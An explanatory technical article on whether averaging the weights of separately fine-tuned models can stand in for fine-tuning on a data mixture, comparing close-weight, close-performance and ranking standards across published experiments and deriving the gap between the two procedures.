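# Averaging separately fine-tuned models as a substitute for fine-tuning on a data mixture

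## The two procedures and three meanings of "approximates"

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network on a smaller, more specialized collection of examples, after a long and expensive first round of training on general data called pre-training. A developer with several such collections, say of mathematics problems, computer code and medical questions, usually mixes them and fine-tunes one model on the mixture. The alternative is to fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each collection and then average the copies' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to form a single model. Whether averaging can substitute for training on the mixture depends on whether the two procedures must give the same weights, the same performance, or only the same ranking of different mixtures.

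### Training on a mixture and averaging experts

A neural network computes its outputs using a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. We write θ for the whole list, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. A loss function L(θ, D) measures how badly the network with parameters θ does on a dataset D, and training lowers the loss in many small steps. At each step, an algorithm called the optimiser takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves θ a short way in roughly the opposite direction. The learning rate controls how far θ moves. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset.

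Write θ0 for the base model, the pre-trained network from which every fine-tuning run starts, and D1, …, DN for the datasets. Mixture weights w1, …, wN are non-negative shares that sum to one. During training on the mixture, each example comes from dataset i with probability wi, so the loss that training lowers is the weighted sum

Σ wi L(θ, Di).

Joint training starts at θ0 and lowers this sum in a single run. The result is the jointly trained model.

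Averaging needs N runs. Each starts at θ0 and uses one dataset only, which gives N experts, θ1 to θN. The merged model is their weighted average,

Σ wi θi,

with the mixture's shares as the weights. If a certain parameter is 0.20 in a mathematics expert and 0.40 in a code expert, then for a mixture of 70% mathematics and 30% code its merged value is 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.26. The same sum applies to every parameter, so the experts must share one architecture.

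In joint training, every step depends on all the datasets and starts from the parameters that earlier joint steps produced. The experts are trained separately, so their parameters move apart without this correction, and the effects of the datasets are combined only in the final average. Because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, there is no general guarantee that the two procedures produce the same parameters, or models that perform equally well.

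### Reasons to want a substitute

The main reason is the number of possible mixtures. Seven datasets have 2⁷ − 1 = 127 non-empty subsets, so finding the best one to train on would take 127 joint fine-tuning runs. With averaging, a developer fine-tunes only seven experts, one per dataset, and then computes an average for each subset, which takes little compute. *Merge to Mix* (Tao, Vinken and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on image and language tasks. If the datasets are of equal size and each run makes the same number of passes, the 127 joint runs take as long as 448 expert runs, because each dataset belongs to 64 of the subsets. If the shares can also vary in steps of one eighth, there are 165 ways to divide a mixture among four datasets and 3,003 among seven.

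Each average still needs testing, but testing takes far less processor time than training. In *Decouple Searching from Training* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), training a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) took 46 hours of processor time, and one round of benchmarks took 0.3 hours.

However, published savings can combine the effects of training fewer models and training each on fewer tokens. *MergeMix* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a hundredfold reduction in the tokens needed to search for a mixture, from 2 trillion to 20 billion. It compares four experts trained on 5 billion tokens each with ten trial mixtures of 200 billion tokens each. The shorter runs therefore account for a factor of 40, and training four models instead of ten accounts for only a factor of 2.5. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*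 (2026) also evaluates candidate mixtures by varying the merge weights of already-trained models, although each of those models was trained on its own mixture.

Some datasets cannot be pooled. Two hospitals may be unable to share patient records but free to share model weights, so each could fine-tune a copy of the same base model and share the result. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro et al., 2022) points out that combining fine-tuned models in this way requires no access to the training data. The hospitals have to use the average itself, whereas the developer with 127 subsets will train a model on the winning mixture and can discard the averages.

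### Close weights, close performance, the same ranking

The strictest standard is **close weights**, meaning that the merged model and the jointly trained model are near each other in parameter space. A natural yardstick is the distance between two runs of the same recipe that differ only in their random seed, which sets such things as the order of the examples. *Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) measured this on a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions. Two ordinary fine-tuning runs ended 6.71 units apart. The average of four experts was 8.30 units from a model trained jointly on all their data, or 1.24 times as far.

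Being about as close to the joint model as a second seed evidently wasn't enough to make the averaged model perform like it. Khan and colleagues measured how much of the experts' improvement over an ordinary fine-tune each model achieved. The averaged model achieved 52% and the joint model 120%, more than the experts themselves.

**Close performance** requires only that the merged model and the jointly trained one score nearly the same on some measure of quality f, such as accuracy on a benchmark. Their weights can be quite different. For example, exchanging two hidden units of a network, along with all their connections, changes the parameter list but not the network's outputs. Because the standard is relative to f, a merged model may match the jointly trained one on mathematics and fall well short on code.

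The weakest meaning is **the same ranking**, which only requires the merged models to put candidate mixtures in the same order as the jointly trained models do. Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2026) explicitly adopt this standard in *Linear Model Merging Unlocks Simple and Scalable Multimodal Data Mixture Optimization* and do not expect weights or absolute performance to match. The invented accuracies below, in percent, show how the rankings can agree even when performance differs.

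| Mixture (mathematics / code) | Jointly trained model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 62 | 55 |
| 60 / 40 | 69 | 61 |
| 40 / 60 | 74 | 66 |
| 20 / 80 | 71 | 64 |

Every merged model is 7 or 8 points worse than its counterpart, which would be a serious failure for the hospitals. The gap doesn't hurt the developer, because the 40/60 mixture ranks first in both columns.

The usual measure of rank agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of mixtures and d is the difference between a mixture's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. In the table ρ is 1. If the merged models had swapped the two best mixtures, ρ would be 0.8, and the developer would train on the 20/80 mixture. Swapping the two worst would also give 0.8, but the developer would still train on the best mixture. Selection regret, the performance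 lost by training on the mixture that the merged models rank first, would be 3 points in the first case and 0 in the second.

Both patterns occur in a real comparison by Li and colleagues, who combined one mathematics dataset and one code dataset in four proportions, with 30 billion training tokens per run. As the share of mathematics rose from 20% to 80%, the merged models scored 8.1, 11.2, 15.3 and 20.0 on mathematics benchmarks, and the models trained on mixed data scored 11.8, 15.1, 18.3 and 20.0. Both methods rank the proportions in the same order, but at 20% mathematics the merged model scored almost a third lower than the mixed-data model. On code, the merged models' scores fell steadily from 30.1 to 15.4, while the mixed-data models peaked at 31.5 with 40% mathematics, just above their 30.9 at 20%. Choosing the proportion with the best merged code score would have given a mixed-data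 model about 0.6 points below the best one, a difference that might well reverse if the training runs were repeated.

Meeting one of these standards does not guarantee meeting another. Close weights give close performance if performance changes slowly between the two points, but the hospital-style comparison by Khan and colleagues shows that this cannot be assumed. Close performance gives the same ranking only if the mixtures' scores differ by more than the errors. In one experiment by Berasi and colleagues, with four datasets and a 2-billion-parameter model for images and text, average accuracy over 14 benchmarks was 64.8% for the median mixture and 65.5% for the best. Merged models could each come within one point of their counterparts and still give a different ranking. An error that lowers every mixture's score by the same amount, however large, does not change the ranking.

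So a result under one standard is not necessarily evidence for another. Wang and colleagues, for example, justify averaging with an approximate calculation of the weights but test it mainly by comparing ranks. High rank agreement in their experiments supports their use of merged models, but the ranks could agree even if the weights were far apart.

### The weighted average and the scaled sum

Much of the literature describes merging in terms of task vectors. A task vector is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights, τi = θi − θ0. Because the mixture weights sum to one, the merged model is also the base model plus a weighted average of task vectors:

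Σ wi θi = θ0 + Σ wi τi.

Task arithmetic, the method of Ilharco and colleagues, instead adds up the task vectors and multiplies the total by a scaling coefficient λ, which gives θ0 + λ Σ τi. Setting λ = 1/N turns this into the plain average of the experts:

θ0 + (1/N) Σ (θi − θ0) = (1/N) Σ θi,

since the N copies of θ0 inside the sum, divided by N, cancel the one outside it.

Other values of λ produce a different model. Suppose a parameter is 1.0 in the base model, 1.2 in one expert and 1.4 in another, so the changes are 0.2 and 0.4. The result is 1.3 when λ = 1/2, halfway between the experts, and 1.6 when λ = 1, larger than both. In general, a λ below 1/N keeps part of the base model in the average, while a λ above 1/N gives the base model a negative weight and pushes the result outside the region the experts span.

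The choice of λ can matter a great deal. Khan and colleagues combined four experts, measuring each expert's changes from an ordinary fine-tuned model rather than the original base model. General accuracy rose by 1.7 points at λ = 1/4 and fell by 9.0 at λ = 1. Ilharco and colleagues choose λ by testing several values on held-out validation data. A good result for task arithmetic is therefore a result for the best of several scaled sums, and it is evidence about the plain average only when the chosen λ is near 1/N. Tuning λ also requires some data from the tasks, which weakens the claim that merging needs none.

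### Conditions of a fair comparison

To attribute a difference to averaging, an experimenter has to give both procedures the same base model, optimiser, learning rate, total data and number of steps, but the last two requirements conflict. Suppose there are four datasets of 100,000 examples each and the batch size is 100. Training one expert for one epoch takes 1,000 steps. A joint run over all four datasets uses the same total data as the four experts together, but it takes 4,000 steps. In general, a joint run over N datasets of equal size takes about N times as many steps as one expert. If the joint run is limited to 1,000 steps, it covers only 25,000 examples from each dataset.

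Experimenters have settled this differently. Berasi and colleagues give every expert and every joint run the same budget, normally 100,000 examples, and Wang and colleagues give each run 25 billion tokens in their two-dataset test. With equal budgets, the merged model draws on more data than the jointly trained one. Khan and colleagues instead train the joint model on the union of the experts' data and run every model for four epochs. Their joint run had 5,544 training examples and each expert had between 3,261 and 3,579. Because the experts shared most of their examples, the joint run took only 1.5 to 1.7 times as many steps as a single expert, rather than four times as many.

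The convention also determines which merged model should be compared with the jointly trained one. While the weights have moved only a little, the changes from the separate datasets roughly add up. A joint run over the whole union then resembles the full sum of task vectors (λ = 1), and a joint run no longer than one expert's resembles the average. Li and colleagues start from the rule that training on two datasets together changes the weights by about the sum of the separate changes, and conclude that weighted averages approximate training on a mixture. That conclusion also requires the assumption that a dataset with a 30% share contributes about 30% of the change it would make alone.

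Run length also affects the learning rate when the rate declines during each run, as it does for Berasi and colleagues. Under such a schedule, a run four times as long spends four times as many steps at high rates. Wang and colleagues keep the rate constant for their experts. Each dataset's weight in the average must also match its share of the mixture. The language datasets of Tao and colleagues range from 6,259 to 50,000 examples. A plain average of experts weights the smallest and largest datasets equally, but the smallest would supply far fewer examples to the pooled data.

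Finally, the outcome of joint training varies with the random seed. Khan and colleagues trained jointly with two seeds, and the two models differed by 4.0 points in accuracy on multilingual questions. A gap of that size between a merged model and a jointly trained one may be due to the seed alone.

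## What the model soup and task arithmetic experiments measured

Two 2022 papers did much to popularize combining the weights of fine-tuned models. The model soup experiments averaged models trained on the same data. The task arithmetic experiments combined models trained on different tasks, but compared the result with single-task experts. Neither result therefore settles whether averaging can replace training on a mixture. Later experiments include a jointly trained model, and their results range from a clear loss for the plain average to a partial win.

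### Model soups

Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the run that scores best on held-out validation data and discard the others. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the runs instead. Their uniform soup is the plain average of every run. Their greedy soup starts with the best run and tries adding the others in order of validation accuracy, keeping each one only if the new average scores at least as well on the validation data. A greedy soup therefore cannot do worse than the best single run on those data.

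The main experiment used CLIP ViT-B/32, a network pre-trained on images paired with text. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned it 72 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and randomly varied the learning rate, the number of epochs, the changes applied to the training images and other settings. They tested the models on ImageNet and on five "shifted" test sets, which contain sketches, unusual viewpoints and other pictures unlike the training data. For comparison, they built an ensemble, which runs all the models and averages their outputs. Accuracies are in percent.

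| Model | ImageNet | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single run | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The uniform soup did slightly worse than the best run on ImageNet. Some runs with high learning rates had moved so far that the straight line between their weights and those of other runs crossed a region of high error. The greedy soup left such runs out and averaged only five of the 72. With a much larger network, ViT-G/14, a greedy soup of 14 out of 58 models reached 90.94% on ImageNet, compared with 90.72% for the run with the best validation score. The previous record was 90.88%.

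These experiments show that an average of separately fine-tuned models can work very well. They don't test whether averaging can replace fine-tuning on a mixture, because the datasets D1, …, DN are all ImageNet. Any weighted mixture of them is also ImageNet, so the "jointly trained model" is just one more run on the same task.

In an appendix to the paper, Wortsman and colleagues averaged the original CLIP model with six copies fine-tuned on different datasets, including photographs of food, cars and textures. Each dataset has its own list of categories, so they froze the final layer and averaged only the rest of the network. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images that none of the copies had been trained on, the averaged model beat the original CLIP by 6.4 percentage points. They did not compare it with a model trained on all six datasets together, so joint training might have produced a larger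 or smaller gain.

### Task arithmetic on eight image tasks

Ilharco and colleagues tested the harder case, in which each expert is trained on a different task. They fine-tuned CLIP models on eight image classification tasks, including recognising car models, traffic signs, handwritten digits and types of land in satellite pictures. They then merged the experts by task arithmetic, with one tuned λ for the whole sum. The language experiments used T5-base, a text model, and tasks from GLUE, a set of language understanding tests. In these, they added task vectors from publicly shared models to a model already fine-tuned on one GLUE task to see whether its accuracy on that task would rise, so they did not test whether merging could produce one model for all the tasks.

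For the image tasks, the task arithmetic experiments measured normalised accuracy, which is the merged model's accuracy on a task divided by the accuracy of the model fine-tuned on that task alone, averaged over the tasks. Later papers use task arithmetic as a standard baseline. In *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025), plain task arithmetic reached normalised accuracies of 77%, 77% and 90% with three CLIP models, and between 85% and 91% with three sizes of T5.

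A merged model that scores 77% of what the experts score has gained less than 77% of what fine-tuning can add, because the base model already has some skill at the tasks. If the base model scored 55% of what the experts score, the merged model would have gained only about half of what fine-tuning can add. The 77% figure also compares the merged model with a set of experts, each used only on its own task, while the real alternative is one jointly trained model. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), jointly trained versions of PaLM-2, a Google language model, reached 96% to 99% of the experts' performance at sizes from 1 to 64 billion parameters. The models and tasks differ from those of the CLIP experiments, so the difference between the two figures is not the true gap. But a merged model that keeps 77% or even 90% of expert accuracy may well be noticeably less accurate than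 a jointly trained one.

### Why near-orthogonal task vectors seemed important

Ilharco and colleagues also noticed that task vectors from different tasks are usually almost at right angles. The measure is the cosine similarity,

cos(τ1, τ2) = τ1 · τ2 / (‖τ1‖ ‖τ2‖),

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposite ones. They suggested that near-orthogonality lets task vectors add up with little interference. The geometry gives this some support. If two task vectors have the same length and a cosine of c, adding the second multiplies the movement along the first by 1 + c. At c = −0.5 half of the first expert's change disappears, and at c = 0 all of it survives.

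But an expert's loss can also depend on directions in which that expert never moved. Consider a network with two parameters, x and y, that starts at (0, 0), and let the two losses be

L1 = (x − 1)² + 4y² and L2 = 4x² + (y − 1)².

Fine-tuning on the first dataset moves the network to (1, 0), and fine-tuning on the second moves it to (0, 1), so the task vectors are exactly orthogonal. At the average, (0.5, 0.5), both losses are 1.25, worse than the starting value of 1. Joint training on equal shares ends at (0.2, 0.2), where both losses are 0.8. The average fails because each expert moves in a direction to which the other loss is very sensitive. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) identify weight disentanglement as the crucial factor. This property is more demanding than orthogonality and requires each task vector to affect the network's outputs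 only on inputs from its own task.

Unrelated vectors also tend to have small cosines. Two random directions in a million-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.001 in size. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compared the cosine between two experts with the values for random weight changes of the same form and for two stages of the same training run. The experts' cosine, 0.06 to 0.10, was well above the random value and well below the same-run value, so their weight changes had a small but real overlap in direction.

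Researchers disagree about how well the cosine between task vectors predicts the result of merging. McClendon describes an experiment in which Xiong and colleagues (2024) made task vectors more similar without changing how well each expert did its own task, and the merged model's performance collapsed. Marczak and colleagues (2025) found only a weak correlation between cosine and the benefit of merging. Two task vectors can have a small cosine overall and still overlap heavily in the few directions that most affect the network's behaviour.

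In the soup experiments, too, averaging two runs helped more when their changes were closer to perpendicular. Because both runs used the same training data, a wide angle reflects different settings or random seeds, and the benefit resembles that of an ensemble whose members make different mistakes. The result therefore provides little evidence about interference between tasks.

### Merged models against models trained on the mixture

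In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) made an early direct comparison for safety training. They fine-tuned three copies of Aya 23, a multilingual language model with 8 billion parameters: one on general instructions, one on safe answers to adversarial requests, and one on a mixture with 15% safety data. They then merged the first two models and compared the result with the mixture-trained model in six languages. GPT-4 judged how often each model gave harmful answers and how often its answers to general questions were better than Aya 23's.

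With plain weighted averaging, the merged model did better than the mixture-trained model on general questions but worse on safety. It won 76.0% of comparisons with Aya 23 and cut harmful answers by 49.1%, while the mixture-trained model won 67.4% and cut them by 56.6%. The pattern was the same after direct preference optimisation, a further kind of training that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The merged model then won 75.0% of comparisons and cut harmful answers by 48.6%, while the mixture-trained model won 71.0% and cut them by 54.7%. These figures are averages over languages, and the results differed greatly between languages. In English, the plain average of the preference-trained models did almost 25 points worse on safety than the mixture-trained model.

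The paper's conclusion that merging beats mixing is based on other ways of combining the weights, mainly SLERP, which interpolates between two models along an arc instead of a straight line. After ordinary fine-tuning, SLERP beat the mixture by 5.2 points on general questions and about 1.6 on harm. After preference training, the margins were 7.0 and 3.1 points.

However, the design favours merging. Aakanksha and colleagues chose the merge weights by searching over 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, but fixed the mixture used for comparison at 15% safety data. The search did not include the matching weight of 0.15. A merged model could therefore win because it balanced the two aims better, and another mixture might have beaten the 15% one by as much. Their results for the plain average are also hard to reconcile with each other. In a separate test of the merge weights, a safety weight of only 0.3 was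 enough to beat the mixture on harm, but in the main results the plain average loses on harm in both kinds of training.

Their experiment on languages is better matched. They fine-tuned one expert per language, each with 15% safety data, and compared the merged model with one model trained on all six languages at the same ratio. Merging reduced harmful answers by up to 6.6 points more and raised general performance by up to 3.8 points. They merged with TIES, which drops the smallest changes from each task vector, calculates whether the total change to each parameter is an increase or a decrease, and averages only the changes in that direction. The result is good evidence for TIES, but a plain average might have done worse. Tao and colleagues used plain averages and also found some cases where merged models outperformed models trained on the same mixture.

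*MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested merging more broadly, using eight base models from the Llama and Gemma families with 2 to 9 billion parameters. It fine-tuned each model separately on five areas (instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety) and compared eight merging methods, including the plain average and task arithmetic. The best methods recovered about 80% of the fine-tuned models' performance with the smaller pre-trained models and over 90% with the larger ones. Jointly trained models generally performed better than merged ones in the five areas, particularly where the tasks did not conflict and the data could be balanced.

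Merged models did better on tasks outside the training data, such as general knowledge, reading comprehension and translation from French. He and colleagues attribute this to the merged models staying closer to the base model. A small λ preserved more of the base model's abilities, but task arithmetic needed a larger λ for good results on the five areas, and some of those abilities were lost. Which procedure looks better therefore depends on the choice of benchmarks. He and colleagues also found that testing different values of λ and other settings can take longer than the merging itself. Plain averaging avoids this testing.

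*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of the plain average. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and is rewarded for good ones. All runs started from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. One expert was trained on each of five datasets, covering mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and the use of software tools, and a joint model was trained on all five. The scores below are averages over nine benchmarks. The last column is each model's gain over the starting model divided by the joint model's gain.

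| Model | Average score | Share of the joint model's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.0 | 0% |
| Plain average of the experts | 53.7 | 44% |
| Task arithmetic | 60.2 | 93% |
| TIES | 61.0 | 99% |
| Jointly trained model | 61.2 | 100% |

The plain average, which is task arithmetic at λ = 1/5, evidently keeps too little of each expert's change when the experts have learned different things. The loss varies by benchmark. On IFBench, which tests precise instruction following, the plain average scored 40.8, compared with 38.4 for the starting model and 61.2 for the joint model. On one of the two coding benchmarks, it scored 57.7, slightly more than the joint model's 56.6.

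In the table's near-tie for task arithmetic and TIES, the experts had trained for twice as many steps in total as the joint model. Each of the five experts trained for 400 steps, while the joint run took 1,000 steps and used 64% of the experts' combined processor time. (The paper's figure of 58% also counts distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the experts. The model labelled "Merging" in its main results is this distilled model, not an average of weights.) When the experts trained for only 200 steps each, which made the totals equal, joint training scored 4.15 points higher on average.

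Models with nearly equal averages on the nine benchmarks can still differ in how well they check their own answers. *To Mix or To Merge* also had the models judge whether their answers were correct after reading the full reasoning behind them. On this task, a weight-merged model averaged 82.3 and the jointly trained model averaged 58.1, compared with 83.3 for the starting model.

McClendon made a similar comparison on a smaller scale, with Qwen3-8B and AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and computer apps. One expert was trained on easy tasks, another on medium tasks, and a joint model on both. McClendon merged the experts with TIES and with RAM+, which averages the changes to parameters that both experts altered and enlarges changes made by only one. Both methods came close to a plain average because nearly all the changes were to parameters that both experts altered, and the two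 experts' changes were in almost unrelated directions.

The base model solved 6.6% of 168 test tasks, and the models trained with reinforcement learning all solved between 12% and 16%. The differences between the merged models and the joint model were well within what chance could produce (p = 1.00 for RAM+ and 0.66 for TIES). This is weak evidence that they perform equally well, because the margin of error on 168 tasks is about 5 points either way at a success rate of 14%, and the test could not distinguish the joint model from the single-difficulty experts either. The merged models scored below the others on a finer measure that gives credit for partly completed tasks, but McClendon warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, partly because the models' ranking changed with the measure.

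### Which standard each experiment tests

| Experiment | Merged model compared with | Standard tested |
|---|---|---|
| Wortsman and colleagues, main experiments | Single runs on the same dataset | None |
| Ilharco and colleagues, image tasks | Single-task experts | None |
| Aakanksha and colleagues, safety and general data | Model trained on a mixture with a fixed 15% share | Close performance, with unmatched shares |
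| Aakanksha and colleagues, six languages | Model trained on all the languages | Close performance |
| He and colleagues | Model trained on all five areas | Close performance |
| *To Mix or To Merge* | Model trained on all five datasets | Close performance |
| McClendon | Model trained on both difficulty levels | Close performance, inconclusive |

None of these experiments tests whether merged models rank mixtures correctly, which would require joint training on several mixtures. Aakanksha and colleagues trained on 0%, 15% and 100% safety data, but the 0% and 100% models are the experts themselves, so only the 15% model was trained on a mixture. The comparisons also don't provide evidence that a merged model's weights are close to those of the jointly trained model. Khan and colleagues measured that distance, but McClendon measured only the angle between the two experts.

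## When averaging and joint training give the same weights

If every run takes a single gradient step on its full dataset, the average of the experts has the same weights as the jointly trained model. After more steps, the weights usually differ by an amount that depends on how the curvature of the loss varies between datasets. The average can undershoot or overshoot the joint model, and the experts' weights alone are not enough to tell which.

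### One gradient step

Let gi be the gradient of L(θ, Di) at the base model. In full-batch gradient descent, each step uses the gradient over the whole dataset instead of a small batch. One step at learning rate η takes expert i from θ0 to θ0 − ηgi. Since the mixture weights sum to one, the merged model is

Σ wi (θ0 − ηgi) = θ0 − η Σ wi gi.

Joint training lowers the weighted loss Σ wi L(θ, Di). The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, so the first joint step also ends at θ0 − η Σ wi gi.

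This proof holds for any network and any datasets, provided the gradients exist. It requires all runs to start from the same parameters and use the same learning rate, and each expert's merge weight to equal its dataset's share of the mixture. It covers only the first step, because after that each expert computes its gradient at its own parameters, while the joint run computes the gradients for all datasets at the same parameters.

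### The gap after several steps

The curvature Hi is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of dataset i's loss. Moving the parameters by a small vector d changes the gradient by about Hi d.

Take a run on any loss with gradient g and curvature H at the base model. After t steps the parameters have moved by about −ηtg, so the gradient there is about g − ηtHg. Adding up T such steps gives a total movement of

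−ηTg + [η²T(T−1)/2] Hg,

with an error proportional to η³. The second term corrects for the change in the gradient along the way. Near a minimum the slope becomes gentler, so the later steps are shorter than the first.

For expert k, the gradient and curvature are gk and Hk. For the joint run they are the weighted means ḡ = Σ wk gk and H̄ = Σ wk Hk. When the experts' average movement is subtracted from the joint run's movement, the terms in η cancel, which leaves

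joint − merged ≈ [η²T(T−1)/2] (H̄ḡ − Σ wk Hk gk) = −[η²T(T−1)/2] Σ wk (Hk − H̄)(gk − ḡ).

The last sum is a weighted covariance between curvature and gradient across the datasets. It is zero if the datasets all have the same gradient at the base model or all have the same curvature. Both conditions hold when the experts are all fine-tuned on the same dataset, as in a model soup.

A network with one parameter shows where the gap comes from. Let the two losses be

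L1 = θ²/2 and L2 = 9(θ − 1)²/2,

with equal weights, a start at θ = 0 and η = 0.01. The gradients at the start are 0 and −9, and the curvatures are 1 and 9. The first expert already sits at its minimum and never moves. The second moves to 0.09, so the average after one step is 0.045, which is also where the joint run arrives.

On the second step, expert 2's gradient at 0.09 is −8.19. The joint run is at 0.045, further from dataset 2's minimum, so its gradient from dataset 2 is larger, at −8.595. The joint run has also moved away from dataset 1's minimum, which adds a gradient of 0.045 in the opposite direction. The joint step is therefore 0.01 × (8.595 − 0.045)/2 = 0.04275, compared with 0.01 × 8.19/2 = 0.04095 for the average. After two steps, the joint model is at 0.08775 and the average is at 0.08595. The difference is 0.0018, as the formula predicts.

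| Steps | Joint model | Average | Actual gap | Gap from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.08775 | 0.08595 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| 10 | 0.361 | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.081 |
| 100 | 0.895 | 0.500 | 0.395 | 8.91 |

The formula is accurate only while the learning rate times the number of steps times the curvature is well below one. For dataset 2, this product is 0.18 after two steps, 0.9 after ten and 9 after a hundred, which is far too large for the formula to be useful. A small learning rate therefore may not keep the models close if training runs for many steps.

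If the losses are exactly quadratic and have the same curvature H, the merged and joint models coincide after any number of steps. Each expert's step takes θ to θ − ηH(θ − θi*), where θi* is the minimum of its own loss, and the average of these steps is the joint run's step. For other losses, equal curvature at the base model removes only the η² term of the gap. A gap can still appear at order η³ because the curvature changes differently along each expert's path.

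### Interference between datasets and slowing within them

Wang and colleagues derived the same gap to justify MergeMix, their method for choosing data mixtures with merged models. In the appendix that contains the full calculation, they split it into two parts:

joint − merged ≈ ½(ηT)² [Σ wk wj Hk gj − Σ wk(1 − wk) Hk gk],

where the first sum runs over all pairs of different datasets. (In the paper's main text, the expert's second-order term has the wrong sign.) They use T² where the exact count is T(T−1). This hardly matters for long runs, but after a single step their expression gives a gap when the true gap is zero.

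They call the first sum cross-domain interference and the second self-domain scaling. Interference arises because, in joint training, movement caused by dataset j changes the gradient of dataset k. Self-domain scaling arises because an expert moves along its own gradient at full strength, so that gradient fades sooner than it does in joint training, where the dataset has only a share wk of the influence. In the one-parameter example, on the second step, interference sets the joint model back by 0.000225 and self-domain scaling moves it ahead by 0.002025, leaving it 0.0018 ahead.

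Wang and colleagues then measured curvature in four kinds of training data: mathematics, code, instruction data and general web text. For each pair they computed

γkj = (‖Hk gj‖ / ‖gj‖) / (‖Hk gk‖ / ‖gk‖),

which compares how strongly dataset k's gradient responds to movement along dataset j's gradient and to movement along its own. The cross-domain responses were consistently smaller than the self-responses. The experts' task vectors also had generally low cosine similarities. Wang and colleagues take the weak cross-domain responses to mean that the error of averaging is fairly small.

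Weak interference between datasets isn't enough to make averaging and joint training give the same weights, because it leaves the self-domain term in place. If all the cross terms are zero and four datasets have equal shares, the joint run's second-order correction is Σ Hk gk/16 (times ½(ηT)²) and the average's is Σ Hk gk/4 (times the same factor), so the average slows down four times as much. When all the curvatures are equal, the interference is as large as the self-domain term, and the two cancel exactly.

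The measurements suggest that the curvatures are unequal. If datasets k and j had the same Hessian, γkj and γjk would be reciprocals, so they could not both be below one. Self-responses were stronger than cross-responses throughout, which means that each dataset's loss curves most sharply along its own gradient. Wang and colleagues also argue that second-order effects add little to estimates of how much data contribute to training. That may be a better defence of a method that only needs to rank mixtures, but it does not show that the weights are close.

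### Experts trained to convergence

The short-run formula cannot describe experts that have trained until their losses stop falling. For quadratic losses, though, there is an exact answer. Suppose dataset i's loss has its minimum at θi and curvature Hi, so that the gradient at any θ is Hi(θ − θi). The joint optimum is the point where the weighted gradients sum to zero:

Σ wi Hi(θ − θi) = 0, which gives θ = (Σ wi Hi)⁻¹ Σ wi Hi θi.

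This is an average of the experts, each weighted by its curvature and its share of the data. The inverse exists as long as the mixture loss is curved in every direction. If the curvatures are equal, the Hi cancel, leaving the plain weighted average. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) prove this result for two datasets in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*.

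In the one-parameter example, the experts end at 0 and 1, and their average is 0.5. The joint optimum is (1 × 0 + 9 × 1)/(1 + 9) = 0.9, because dataset 2's loss rises nine times as steeply as the parameter moves away from its minimum. The mixture loss is 2.25 at the start, 0.625 at the average and 0.225 at the joint optimum, so averaging achieves about 80% of the possible reduction. Merge weights of 10% and 90% would give 0.9, even though the data shares are equal. With one parameter, if the joint optimum lies between the experts, some pair of merge weights gives it. With many parameters, the ratio of the curvatures usually varies from direction to direction, so no single pair of weights gives the joint optimum in all of them.

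The average can also fall short when the datasets do not conflict at all. Take two parameters, x and y, with a start at (0, 0) and the losses

L1 = (x − 1)²/2 and L2 = (y − 1)²/2.

The first expert moves to (1, 0) and the second to (0, 1). Joint training on equal shares ends at (1, 1), the sum of the task vectors, where both losses are zero. The average of the task vectors is (½, ½), where both losses are 1/8. Each expert leaves one parameter at its starting value because its own loss does not depend on that parameter, so averaging halves the other expert's change to it. The curvature-weighted formula gives (1, 1) because each Hi is zero in the direction that dataset i does not affect. With N such datasets, the plain average keeps only 1/N of each expert's change.

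The number of steps explains much of this difference. Each dataset makes up half of the joint run's mixture, so each parameter moves half as fast as in the relevant expert, but it continues towards 1. At η = 0.01, a joint run of 100 steps reaches 0.394 in both parameters, compared with 0.317 for the average of two 100-step experts. A joint run of 200 steps, the experts' combined total, reaches 0.633, very close to the 0.634 from summing the task vectors. When datasets affect separate parameters, the sum therefore closely approximates a joint run that gives each dataset as many passes as its expert had. This may partly explain why the plain average of five experts in *To Mix or To Merge* gained so much less than task arithmetic with a tuned λ.

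A larger λ is not always better. In the earlier example of orthogonal task vectors, L1 = (x − 1)² + 4y² and L2 = 4x² + (y − 1)² have the same two experts, but the joint optimum is (0.2, 0.2), so the average overshoots it. The right λ is 0.2 for these losses, compared with 1 for the previous pair. The experts are identical in both cases, so λ cannot be chosen from their weights alone. Choosing it requires the curvatures, or data on which to test candidate values.

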